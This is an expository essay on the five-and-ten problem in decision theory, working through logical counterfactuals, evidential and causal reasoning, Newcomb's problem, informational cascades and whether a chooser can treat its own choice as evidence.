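# The five-and-ten problem: why a chooser cannot treat its own choice as it treats someone else's

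## The choice between five dollars and ten, and the ideas it needs

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill from a table, and it cares only about ending up with more money. It should clearly take the ten. But if it knows some facts about itself, several seemingly sound ways of reasoning lead it to take the five.

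An agent here is anything that chooses between actions by working out what each would lead to. It can be a person, but much of the literature uses a computer program, because an author can then write down every step of the reasoning and see which one goes wrong. A money-optimizer is an agent that takes whichever option it concludes is worth more money.

To compare the bills, the agent has to work out what follows from taking each one, including the one it won't take. This is easy if it knows only the rules of the choice, by which taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields ten. But suppose the agent also knows that it always takes the better bill, or that it won't take the five. Both premises are true, and both have consequences for the untaken bill. An agent that knows it always takes the better bill may conclude that if it took the five, the five would have to be the better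 bill. An agent that is sure it won't take the five may be able to prove anything about taking it. The question is which rule of reasoning would still lead an agent with this kind of knowledge to take the ten. LessWrong's *5-and-10*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum where most of the discussion took place, treats this as a question about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation had come out differently.

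Most of the difficulty comes from the word "if". The sentence "If I take the five, I get five dollars" can be a statement of classical logic, a supposition from which to revise one's probabilities, or a claim about what would happen. The three readings agree for this sentence, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

### The "if" of classical logic

In logic, the material conditional "if A then B" means "either not A, or B", so it is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose the agent in fact takes the ten. Then "if the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars" is true, but so are "if the agent takes the five, it gets a million dollars" and "if the agent takes the five, it gets nothing". The million-dollar sentence would be false only if the agent took the five without getting a million, and the agent doesn't take the five. A conditional that is true only because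 its if-clause is false is called vacuously true.

This is more reasonable than it sounds. The sentence "every five in this wallet is genuine" is true of an empty wallet, and mathematicians want it to be. Such sentences cause trouble only when someone uses them to decide what to do.

The principle of explosion, which is closely related to vacuous truth, is the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. The derivation takes four lines. Let B be "the five is worth a million dollars".

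1. The agent takes the five (A).
2. The agent does not take the five (not-A).
3. Either the agent takes the five or the five is worth a million dollars (A or B). This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true half.
4. The five is worth a million dollars (B). This follows from lines 2 and 3: one half of the "or" holds, and line 2 excludes A.

The derivation works for any B. It also explains how a proof can end in a vacuous conditional. A reasoner that has proved not-A and then assumes A has lines 1 and 2. It can then derive any B, drop the assumption, and keep "if A then B" as a valid theorem.

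A proof system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system that proved both "the agent takes the five" and "the agent does not take the five" would, by the principle of explosion, prove every statement, so its proofs would be useless. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only information about the ten is the axiom "the ten is worth one dollar" may never contradict itself, even though the axiom is false.

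An agent that reasons in a sound system can still take the five, because a sound system can prove vacuous truths. Benja Fallenstein gives an example in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013). An agent proves that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 1, so it takes the five. Since it does not take the ten, "if it takes the ten, it gets 1" is vacuously true, and the system has proved nothing false. Vladimir Slepnev, whose models of choice Fallenstein's note builds on, constructed a concrete agent that does this with a sound system. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, explains how such a proof can exist.

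### Supposing an act and setting it

Updating, or conditioning, is the rule for revising probabilities on learning or supposing that something is true. The probability of B given A is the share of the A-cases in which B also holds:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose the table also has a glass cover. On ten days out of a hundred, someone locks the cover over the ten, so the agent has to take the five. On the other ninety days the agent takes the ten, except on two days when its hand slips and it takes the five. The agent therefore takes the five on twelve days, and the cover is locked on ten of those days. Learning that the agent took the five raises the probability that the ten was covered from 10/100 to 10/12, or about 0.83.

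The formula gives no answer when P(A) is zero, because it would then divide by zero. So an agent that is completely certain it will not take the five cannot use updating to work out what it would get by taking it.

Intervention handles the same supposition differently. If an outsider picks a day at random and puts the agent's hand on the five, whatever the agent was going to do, the chance that the cover is down is still 10/100, because the outsider's push has no connection with the cover. The standard technique comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). One draws a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, and gives every node an equation that computes its value from its causes. To intervene on a node, one deletes its equation and sets its value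 by hand. One then infers nothing about the node's former causes from the new value, but recomputes everything downstream as usual. In the example with the two bills, setting the choice to "five" changes the sum in the agent's pocket and leaves the cover where it was. Yudkowsky uses "if-evidentially" for the supposition one updates on and "if-counterfactually" for the value one sets.

Both numbers are correct. Someone who sees the agent take the five and wants to bet on the cover should use 10/12. They should use the other number, which has not changed, to judge whether taking the five brings the cover down.

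### What would have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something were true, whether or not it is. Suppose the ten was available today and the agent took it. "If the agent had taken the five, it would have had five dollars" is true, and "if the agent had taken the five, it would have had a million" is false. The material conditional cannot distinguish these claims because it makes both true. Intervention is one way to work out counterfactuals if one already has the causal graph.

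The sentence "if the agent takes the five, the ten is under glass" shows all three readings coming apart on such a day.

| Reading of "if" | Verdict on "if the agent takes the five, the ten is under glass" |
|---|---|
| Material conditional | True, vacuously; so is "if the agent takes the five, the ten is not under glass" |
| Supposition to update on, for someone who has not seen the table | Probability 10/12 |
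| Counterfactual | False: taking the five would not have lowered the cover |

The counterfactual reading is the closest to what a chooser wants to know, but it is also the hardest to make precise. It requires picturing a world in which the choice is different and as much as possible stays the same, and it is not obvious what to hold fixed. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) opens with this problem in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that comes later. If you had blinked once more a moment ago, it seems that the distant past would have been the same, and it seems just as natural that the laws would have been the same. But the actual past and laws together lead to the actual number of blinks, so at least one of them would have had to be different.

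The difficulty gets worse when the agent is a program. A program's code determines what it returns on a given input, just as arithmetic determines the product of seven and eight. If the program returns "ten", then it is logically impossible for it to return "five" on the same input. A conditional that begins "if the program returned five" is therefore a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose if-clause could not have been true under any past or any laws. "If the program returned five, it would receive five dollars" still sounds right, and "if the program returned five, it would receive a million" still sounds wrong. It is hard to explain why, because there is no consistent situation in which that program returns "five" on that input.

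Gary Drescher argues in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a 2009 talk, that choices occur even in a deterministic universe and need no exemption from its laws. On this view, which the five-and-ten problem assumes, a program with a fixed output can still make a choice. Its output is fixed because its comparison of the options comes out a certain way, so a bad method of comparing still costs it five dollars.

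### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Decision theorists were debating how a chooser should interpret "if I do this" long before the five-and-ten problem was posed, and their standard case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only box B, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The boxes are now closed and the predictor has left. Under evidential decision theory, you update on your own act, weighing each outcome by its probability given that you do it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so you take only box B. Under causal decision theory, you weigh each outcome by its probability when your act is set by intervention. Your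 act cannot change what is already in box B, so whatever the probability p that it holds the million, taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than taking only box B. You therefore take both. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, notes that the dispute has lasted decades and that many theorists are unhappy with either answer. The disagreement is about what to do at the moment of choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that it is uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to taking only box B if you can do so before the prediction.

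Unlike Newcomb's problem, the choice between five dollars and ten involves no predictor and has an undisputed right answer. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can see evidential theorists leave with a million dollars and still maintain that they chose badly. But no school of thought defends taking the five dollars, so a rule of reasoning that leads to that choice is at fault.

### Where the name comes from

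The name has a slightly muddled history. In a note written up from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, Fallenstein refers to what "is called" the 5-and-10 problem and links to a comment under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). That post sketches a theory meant to improve on both evidential and causal decision theory. The linked comment is very probably Drescher's, since no other comment in the thread fits.

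Drescher imagines an agent with actions numbered A1, A2 and so on, each worth its own number. The agent has valued A7 at 7 and turns to A6. It knows that it maximises utility, so it infers that if it chose A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact A6 is worth 6. Drescher calls this the usual problem of counterfactual inference, which is deciding which facts to hold fixed under a supposition and which to let vary. Different answers give different decision theories. Replacing A6 and A7 with a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill gives the money-optimizer's argument. It is unclear who made the replacement.

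The problem may have an older version. In the same thread, Yudkowsky tentatively recalls an example from Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), which deals at length with choice and with reasoning about what would happen if things were different. In the example, someone observes that people usually cross the street only when it is safe, and concludes that he can make it safe by deciding to cross. That person infers the state of the traffic from his own decision, much as the agent with the numbered actions infers the value of A6 from its own choice. Drescher's comment cites the book for a point about probabilities, not as the source of A6 and A7, so the street-crossing example is the earliest version that can be identified with any confidence.

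The name "five-and-ten problem" refers to at least two different arguments, which break down at different steps. Fallenstein links to an argument about an agent that knows it is a maximiser, but uses the name for an agent that searches for proofs and acts on a vacuous one. Both uses have survived. LessWrong's entry gives the money-optimizer's argument as one version of the problem and an argument from explosion, "sometimes known as the heavy ghost problem", as another. In the second version, the agent first concludes that it will never take the five, and then derives an arbitrary payoff from the false assumption that it does.

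## An onlooker who sees someone else take the five

The money-optimizer argues that this agent takes the better bill and this agent takes the five, so the five is the better bill. This can be good reasoning when the agent is somebody else. Suppose a stranger, B, holds both bills to the light and takes the five, watched by an onlooker across the room who has not seen the bills up close. Either the ten is worthless (a forgery, say), or B chose carelessly, or both. How likely she should consider each explanation depends on how common worthless tens are and how often people like B are careless.

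### The onlooker's calculation

Let the ten be worthless with probability 0.02 and B careful with probability 0.9, and let the two be independent, so that a bad ten makes B neither more nor less careful. A careful B takes the better bill. A careless B picks at random and so takes the five half the time. Over 1,000 such tables, the onlooker should expect this:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
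| The ten is worthless | 18 tables; B takes the five at all 18 | 2 tables; B takes the five at 1 |
| The ten is genuine | 882 tables; B takes the five at none | 98 tables; B takes the five at 49 |

B takes the five at 68 tables. The ten is worthless at 19 of them, so its probability of being worthless is now 19/68, or about 0.28. B was careless at 50 of them, which gives about 0.74. The two figures add up to slightly more than one because at one table both things went wrong. The updating formula gives the same answer:

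P(worthless given five) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.068

B's choice has made a worthless ten fourteen times as likely as before, but carelessness is still the better explanation.

Now suppose B is careful with probability 0.99. Over 10,000 tables, B takes the five at 248. The ten is worthless at 199 of these and B is careless at 50, so the probabilities are about 0.80 and 0.20, and a worthless ten is now a more likely explanation than carelessness.

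The probability that the ten is worthless, given that B took the five, is higher in the second case even though worthless tens are no more common. Per 1,000 tables, B takes the five when the ten is worthless 19 times in the first case and 19.9 times in the second. But the number of times a careless B takes the five when the ten is genuine drops from 49 to 4.9, so a worthless ten becomes the more likely explanation. If c is the probability that B is careful, B's choice multiplies the odds that the ten is worthless by (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 19 when c is 0.9 and 199 when c is 0.99. The odds start at 1 to 49, so they become even at c = 0.96.

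At c = 1 the onlooker has to conclude that the ten is worthless, since a B who is always careful would take the five only if it were. This is exactly the inference the money-optimizer makes, and for her it is correct. She must start with some doubt about the ten, though. If she were certain both that the ten is good and that B is careful, B's taking the five would have probability zero, and she could not update on it.

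Suppose the host now puts another five beside the same ten and offers the onlooker the choice. If c is 0.9, the ten is worth about $7.21 to her on average, so she should take it, even after watching B leave it. If c is 0.99, the ten is worth only about $1.98, so she should take the five, as B did.

### What makes B's choice evidence

The inference works because B may have seen something that the onlooker has not. The state of the ten affects what B sees when inspecting it, and what B sees affects what a careful B takes. If the onlooker learns that B only tossed a coin, B's choice is no longer evidence about the ten. Of the 50 tables at which a careless B takes the five, one has a worthless ten, so the probability that the ten is worthless returns to 0.02.

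She is also assuming that B wants money. Economists have long argued about a similar inference, under the name of revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining people's preferences by their choices, without reference to anything in their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was very influential, but economists have mostly not followed it in its radical form. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out a standard objection: an observer can infer what someone prefers from a choice only if she also knows what that person believes. In one example, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

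A choice depends on both what the chooser wants and what they believe, so an observer who knows one can infer something about the other. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually assume that buyers have all the relevant information, which lets economists infer what the buyers want. The onlooker instead assumes that B wants money, infers what B believes about the ten, and from that infers something about the ten itself. If B might collect old five-dollar bills, the onlooker has a third explanation to consider, and the other two, that the ten is worthless or that B was careless, become less likely.

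Suppose she then inspects both bills herself and finds the ten genuine. Only the cases in the bottom row of the table remain. B took the five in 49 of them and was careless every time, so she can now infer from B's choice that B was careless, but she learns nothing from it about the bill.

The same holds if the inspection is less conclusive. Suppose she and B have seen the same blurred watermark, and B had nothing else to go on. Given that watermark, B was equally likely to take the five whether the ten was good or bad. B's choice should therefore leave her odds that the ten is good unchanged, and she should remain as unsure as she was after seeing the watermark.

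Philosophers call this screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective who dusts for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at a crime scene. If the detective already knows the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints add nothing to the case against her. The LessWrong page *Screening off* adds that there must be no other path from the fact to the expert's opinion. If a bank clerk had privately warned B about forged tens, the onlooker could still learn something from B's choice, however long she had looked at the bill.

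The case is harder when the onlooker has seen what B saw but doubts her own eye for forgeries. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that if you count an advisor as your epistemic peer, roughly someone as likely as you to be right about the matter, you should give the advisor's conclusion the same weight as your own. Weatherson replies that this works only if the evidence no longer counts separately once someone has judged it, and he argues that it still does. In his view, someone who has read the evidence correctly may treat a supposed peer's misreading of it as a reason to think less of the peer. The dispute matters when the watermarks are blurred, but it does not affect the basic five-and-ten problem, in which the agent knows what each bill is worth.

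### How imitation can go wrong

B inspected the bills, but the next person to take the five may only have watched B. Two papers from 1992 model people who choose in sequence and can see what others chose, but not why. One of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, treats paying attention to earlier choices as rational because they may reflect information one lacks, and the same reason applies to the onlooker. In the paper's opening example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, one of which starts as the favourite, with a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour the other restaurant, but the person whose tip supports the favourite chooses first and goes there. The second person can work out what that tip was. It cancels her own, so she relies on the initial odds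 and follows. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All 100 end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have followed his, and so would everyone after him.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when someone's best choice is the same whatever her private information. Their simplest model, with its units changed, fits the two bills. The host offers one person after another a choice between a good five and the same ten, which is equally likely to be worth $10 or nothing. Each person gets a private glimpse of the ten, which correctly indicates whether it is good with probability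 0.7, and sees what everyone before her took. Anyone who finds the two bills equally attractive tosses a coin.

1. The first person takes the ten if it looked good to her and the five if it looked bad. Everyone can infer her glimpse from her choice.
2. Suppose she took the ten. If it looks good to the second person, he takes it too. If it looks bad, the two glimpses cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose he also took the ten, and it looks bad to the third person. If the ten is good, the probability of these two choices and her bad glimpse is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3, or 0.1785. If it is worthless, the probability is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or 0.1365. (The middle numbers include the chance that the second person tossed a coin.) The ten is therefore good with probability 0.1785/0.315, or about 0.57, and she takes it against the evidence of her own eyes.

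If the first two people take the ten, the third takes it whether or not it looks good to her, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person therefore faces the same calculation she did, as does everyone after that. If the first two people take the five, the opposite cascade starts, and everyone after them leaves the ten even if it looks good to them. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

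If a glimpse is correct with probability p, a long line of people settles on the right bill with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). For p = 0.7 this is about 0.75, hardly better than the 0.7 each person could have achieved alone, and about one line in four settles on the wrong bill. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the work that followed, compares this with a line in which people can also see one another's private information. In that line the evidence keeps accumulating, and people far enough down almost certainly choose correctly.

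An onlooker who sees ninety-nine people in a row take the five may therefore have very little evidence against the ten. If the cascade began with the third person, only the first two choices carried any information, and treating all ninety-nine as separate inspections would be a serious mistake. A small amount of public evidence can also end a cascade. In the worked example, suppose that after many people have taken the ten, the host announces a bad result from a test no more reliable than a single glimpse. The next person to whom the ten also looks bad gives it only a 0.36 probability of being good, and takes the five.

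Trust in B's competence can make things worse for the people who choose later. In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's information is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person defers to her at once, and the whole line ends up relying on her information alone. They mention the Talmud's report that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which keeps the juniors from simply following their elders. They also cite work by Zhang (2010) on kidney transplants, in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

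### A copy with the same information

Watching an exact copy of oneself falls between watching a stranger and making one's own choice. Suppose the onlooker is a program and B is an exact copy of it, with the same code, the same facts and the same view of the bills. The onlooker is still watching another agent, but B has seen nothing that the onlooker hasn't. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that once you have seen a predecessor's private signal, you learn nothing more from the predecessor's action. The onlooker already has B's signal, because it is the same as its own.

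So if both know that the ten is genuine and the copy takes the five, the onlooker has no reason to doubt the ten, however competent it thinks the copy is. If it repeated the earlier calculation with 0.99 for the copy's competence, it would become 80 per cent confident that a bill it has just checked is worthless. That would be a mistake, because the calculation starts from 0.02, which does not take the check into account.

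The onlooker can still learn something about itself from the copy's choice. When two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum, a random fault in one becomes less likely, but an error in the design would appear in both. If the copy took the five because of how it reasons, and not through a random slip, then the onlooker's reasoning would have led it to the five as well. (The dispute over Newcomb's problem is partly about whether an agent should take such a link into account when it chooses.) Once the onlooker has seen the copy take the five, it has information that the copy lacked, so it may be able to correct the error and take the ten.

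*On treating oneself and others as thermometers* (White 2009) describes using other people's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as one reads a thermometer, and asks whether one should treat one's own beliefs the same way. According to Weatherson, a rational person's judgment can be evidence for somebody else, but if she adds it to the evidence from which she formed it, she seems to count that evidence twice. The onlooker would also count evidence twice if it took the copy's choice as further evidence about the ten, as would a chooser that drew conclusions about the bills from its own choice.

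## A chooser who treats its own choice as evidence

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, put the money-optimizer's argument into a form that later discussions quote. Another writer had described a different problem under the name "5-and-10", and Nesov wanted to correct him. In Nesov's version, an agent has to decide between the two bills and reasons like this:

1. Suppose I take the five.
2. I am a money-optimizer, so I take whichever bill is worth more.
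3. So the five is worth more than the ten.
4. So taking the five is the better option.
5. So I should take the five.

One reader could not see how an agent built on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's alternative to the evidential and causal theories, would reason this way. Such an agent's choice depends on which bill is larger, but considering the counterfactual breaks that dependence. The reader also compared the agent to an onlooker, A, who sees another money-optimizer, B, take the five. A would presumably stop believing that B's choice depended on which bill was larger.

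Nesov replied that the whole point of the exercise is to get to the comparison of five and ten correctly. The agent's algorithm determines its action, but the agent does not know in advance what that action is. To evaluate the possibilities, it could consider hypothetical cases, including one in which it takes the five. The agent errs if it draws wrong conclusions from that hypothesis and so ends up with an action that does not depend on comparing the bills.

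The reader's remedy may well work, but it is only one way to compare the options, and an agent does not apply it automatically. The agent needs some procedure for working out what taking the five leads to. If that procedure is ordinary inference from everything the agent believes, including its beliefs about itself, then those beliefs can still affect what it concludes about taking the five.

Someone else remarked that an agent that couldn't solve this problem would be considerably less intelligent than a human. The reply was that such an agent would be unlikely to build interstellar spaceships, but that this doesn't tell us how to build one that avoids the mistake. Another reader asked whether the puzzle reduces to a known difficulty with Löb's theorem. In this form it doesn't, because none of the five steps involves a proof about proofs.

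### Where the argument goes wrong

The first three steps are fine. An onlooker who is certain that B always takes the better bill rightly makes the same inference when B takes the five. But for Nesov's agent, step 3 holds only under the supposition made in step 1. The agent can conclude that if it takes the five, the five is worth more, but by step 5 it has dropped the "if" without justification.

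The chooser also has no reason to think that its choice is evidence about the bills. The onlooker could learn from B's choice because B might have noticed something she had missed. But the chooser computes its choice from what it already knows, so it cannot learn anything new about the bills from that choice, just as a shopper who adds up a list of prices learns nothing new about the prices from the total.

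One sign that the argument is flawed is that it works equally well for the other bill. Suppose I take the ten. I am a money-optimizer, so the ten is worth more, so I should take the ten. The conclusion depends only on which bill the agent considers first.

The agent makes a subtler mistake when it estimates the value of taking the ten while supposing that it leaves the ten on the table. It should instead suppose that it takes the ten, as evidential decision theory requires.

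Suppose the agent applies the onlooker's figures to itself, with a 0.02 chance that the ten is worthless and a 0.9 chance that it chooses carefully. It takes the ten at 932 out of 1,000 tables, and the ten is worthless at only one of those. So the ten is worth about $9.99 if the agent takes it, and the five is worth $5 if the agent takes the five.

| Agent's confidence that it chooses carefully | Value of the five, supposing it takes the five | Value of the ten, supposing it takes the ten | Value of the ten, supposing it takes the five |
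|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5 | $9.989 | $7.21 |
| 0.99 | $5 | $9.999 | $1.98 |
| 1 | $5 | $10 | $0 |

An evidential reasoner compares the two middle columns and takes the ten in every row. Nesov's agent compares the five with the last column. With 0.9 confidence in its own judgment it would still take the ten, but above 0.96 it makes the worse choice and takes the five.

Valuing each bill under its own supposition is not always enough. Suppose the ten is certainly genuine, but there is one chance in a thousand that the five is a rare printing worth $1,000. The five is then worth about $6 on average, so an agent that can't tell a rare printing from a common one should take the ten. But if the agent applies the onlooker's 0.9 to itself, it will reason that a careful chooser would take a rare five, so taking the five multiplies the odds that it is rare by 19. It will then value the five at about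 $23.57 if taken, compared with $10 for the ten. Drescher's agent makes the same kind of mistake when it infers that A6 must be worth at least 7 if it chooses A6.

The error here is in the figure of 19, which describes somebody who may have recognised the printing. An agent that can't recognise it is equally likely to take the five whether it is rare or common. Its choice leaves the odds where they were, and the five is still worth about $6. So evidential reasoning as such does not lead to the five. It does so only when the agent credits its choice with information that the agent doesn't have. (Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor really has linked the contents of the box to the choice.)

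### Which belief gives way

The agent believes that it takes the more valuable bill and that the ten is worth more than the five. If it supposes that it takes the five, at least one of these beliefs must be false under that supposition. Nesov's agent gives up its belief about the money, and it isn't obvious why it should give up that belief rather than the one about itself.

Let the agent be 0.99 confident that it will take the more valuable bill and 0.9999 confident that the ten is worth more, and let the two be independent. That gives four possible cases:

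| | The ten is worth more | The five is worth more |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the more valuable bill | 0.989901 (takes the ten) | 0.000099 (takes the five) |
| It takes the less valuable bill | 0.009999 (takes the five) | 0.000001 (takes the ten) |

If we suppose that the agent takes the five, only two of these cases remain, with probabilities 0.009999 and 0.000099. The first is 101 times as likely as the second. So, on this supposition, the agent should be about 99 per cent confident that it has chosen badly and only about 1 per cent confident that the five is worth more.

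Under the supposition, the agent gives up whichever belief it holds less firmly. If it were 0.9999 confident of choosing well and only 0.99 confident about the bills, the supposition would make it about 99 per cent confident that the five was worth more. If it is certain of choosing well, the bottom row of the table is empty, and all of the probability goes to the five being worth more, although the agent initially gave that only one chance in 10,000. Step 2 of Nesov's argument has this effect because it prevents the agent from concluding that it has made a mistake.

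The revised figures apply only while the agent supposes that it takes the five. It has not learned that it will, so when it considers the ten it starts again from 0.99 and 0.9999. It could also keep a very small probability, say one in ten billion, for the combinations that seem logically impossible, in case its reasoning is wrong. An agent that never assigns exactly zero always has some belief it can revise, so a surprising supposition does not leave it with a contradiction from which anything follows.

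People seem to do something similar. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of someone who knows she will take the ten and is asked what would happen if she took the five. She might answer, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is strange but harmless, because taking the five still looks bad and she still takes the ten. The danger is that an agent could do the reverse, taking the five and making equally strange predictions about taking the ten.

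### When an action has no probability, or almost none

An agent that is certain it won't take the five can't assign any value to taking it, even a low one. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for any consequence of taking the five. The agent might still take the ten if its program ignores options without a value. But if it were certain it would take the five, it couldn't assign a value to the ten for the same reason.

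This kind of certainty is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of one, including the truth about what a given program returns on a given input. An ideal reasoner that knows its own code and input should therefore know what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up this idealisation doesn't remove the problem, because a more limited reasoner may run into it too.

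A real machine that allows for hardware failure can't be certain of its own behaviour. This makes the probability positive, but the resulting answer can be absurd. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, you are confident that you almost always take the left path. You would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged your circuits, but then you would be insane, with many other bad consequences. If that is why you always go left, your reasoning has gone wrong.

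The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose an agent takes the five every day, except on the one day in a million when a cosmic ray damages it. On that day it takes the ten and then walks into traffic. The formula now gives a value for taking the ten, but a very low one, so the undamaged agent keeps taking the five. Its estimate remains accurate because it takes the ten only when it is damaged.

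The estimate is sound as a prediction, and an engineer who sees this agent take the ten should call for a repair. But taking the ten doesn't cause the damage, so the estimate is a bad guide for an undamaged agent deciding which bill to take. If cosmic rays struck one day in a hundred instead of one in a million, the ten would look just as dangerous, as long as damage was the only thing that led the agent to take it. The estimate depends on why the agent might act out of character. If the cause were a slip of the hand unrelated to the bills or the agent's condition, the estimate would be sensible, so some designs make the agent act at random now and then.

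### Whether a chooser must doubt itself

In a 2012 discussion, one commenter took the five-and-ten problem as proof that an agent cannot be certain, while it is choosing, that it will choose optimally. It can still treat its choice as evidence if it assigns a probability between zero and one to choosing optimally. The commenter argued that this would usually do no harm, because choosing any option would be equally strong evidence that the option is best, so the effect cancels out. The agent could still take into account that a choice is good news for some other reason, as in Newcomb's problem.

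A critic replied that it is circular to justify your choice of action by assuming that you choose the best action. The critic also doubted that the evidence would cancel out. If you are certain that you optimise, then choosing either action proves that it is the best one. If your choice gives you no evidence, you are back where you started. Between these extremes, there is no reason for the evidence to be equally strong on both sides. The commenter conceded that it might not be, but thought that a strong enough initial belief that the ten was better would outweigh the difference. The critic asked why you should then update at all, and preferred to set the action by intervention.

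The critic is right that the two choices need not be equally strong evidence. They are in the onlooker's model, because a careless chooser is equally likely to take either bill. Taking the five multiplies the odds that the ten is worthless by 19, and taking the ten multiplies the odds that it is genuine by the same factor. But suppose a careless chooser always takes the ten out of habit. Taking the five would then prove that the ten was worthless, while taking the ten would multiply the odds that it was genuine by only 10. An agent that values each bill on the supposition that it takes that bill would still choose the ten, which it values at about $9.98, over the five, which it values at $5. The imbalance would be a problem if the worth of the five were also in doubt, as with the rare printing.

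The commenter also raised a harder problem with the proposal. If this reasoning leads to the ten, the agent could perhaps use the fact that it will reason this way to prove that it will take the ten, and so recreate the contradiction. The commenter answered that the agent can't prove it will reason this way, because simulating its own decision as part of the decision would never end. There might be a shortcut, but a consistent system contains no proof that would lead to a contradiction. The critic replied that many applications of timeless decision theory seem to require agents to simulate themselves. The commenter then admitted to not knowing the answer, and said the proposal might avoid some of the paradoxes by giving up certainty.

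The argument's conclusion is too strong. An agent can be certain that it will take the better bill without contradiction, as long as it doesn't yet know which bill is better. The contradiction arises only if the agent is certain that it will choose the better bill, is certain that the ten is better, and there is still a real possibility that it will take the five. Giving up any one of these conditions avoids the contradiction. The commenter gives up the first, but an agent could instead give up the third, accepting that it won't take the five, and look for a way of valuing the five that doesn't use the updating formula.

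Another objection to Nesov's argument is that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, which the agent can test by observing what it does. An agent that takes the five learns that it is not a money-optimizer, whatever it believed before. This fits the calculation with 0.99 and 0.9999, in which the agent concludes that it has chosen badly. The objection works well for people, who can judge themselves only by their past behaviour and their intentions, but less well for a program that can read its own code. Such a program may be able to prove that it returns the larger of two numbers, and it would then have no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that ten is larger than five.

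### Whether a deliberator can give odds on its own act

The onlooker's figures imply a probability of 0.068 that the agent will take the five. Nobody objects when an onlooker assigns a probability to an agent's act, but several philosophers, most prominently Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, deny that the agent should assign one to an act it is still deliberating about. Their slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

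*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that it does. On the weak thesis, an agent doesn't assign a probability of zero or one to any option it is choosing between. On the strong thesis, it doesn't assign its options any probabilities at all. The weak thesis would be enough to rule out the 0/0 failure, because an agent that was certain it wouldn't take the five would no longer be choosing between the bills. The strong thesis would rule out every calculation that assigns a probability to the agent's taking the five, including those that lead to the right choice.

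Spohn's main argument, from 1977, is that you don't need these probabilities to make a choice. You choose the act you like most, however likely you are to perform it. To do that, you need to know what each act would lead to and how much you would like that.

Evidential decision theory seems to be a counterexample, since it relies on the updating formula, which divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz replies on the theory's behalf that an agent could have a probability for the consequence given the act without having one for the act itself. But he warns that if the agent has probabilities for the state given each act and for each act given the state, together they fix the probability of the act. The onlooker's figures illustrate this. The chance of taking the five is 0.95 if the ten is worthless and 0.05 if it is genuine. The chance that the ten is worthless is 19/68 given the five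 and 1/932 given the ten. The only probability of taking the five that fits all four numbers is 0.068, so an agent that adopts these figures has implicitly assigned a probability to its own choice.

Spohn also argues from betting. An agent's probability for something should show in the odds at which it is willing to bet on it. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that it will take the five. Without the bet, the agent would take the ten. If it buys the bet and takes the five, it has $5 plus its net winnings, so it should accept whenever the net winnings are more than $5. It should accept a bet that costs $1 and pays $7, and also one that costs $94 and pays $100, because both net $6, although the odds are very different. Since the odds don't affect whether it should accept, there is no betting rate from which to infer a probability.

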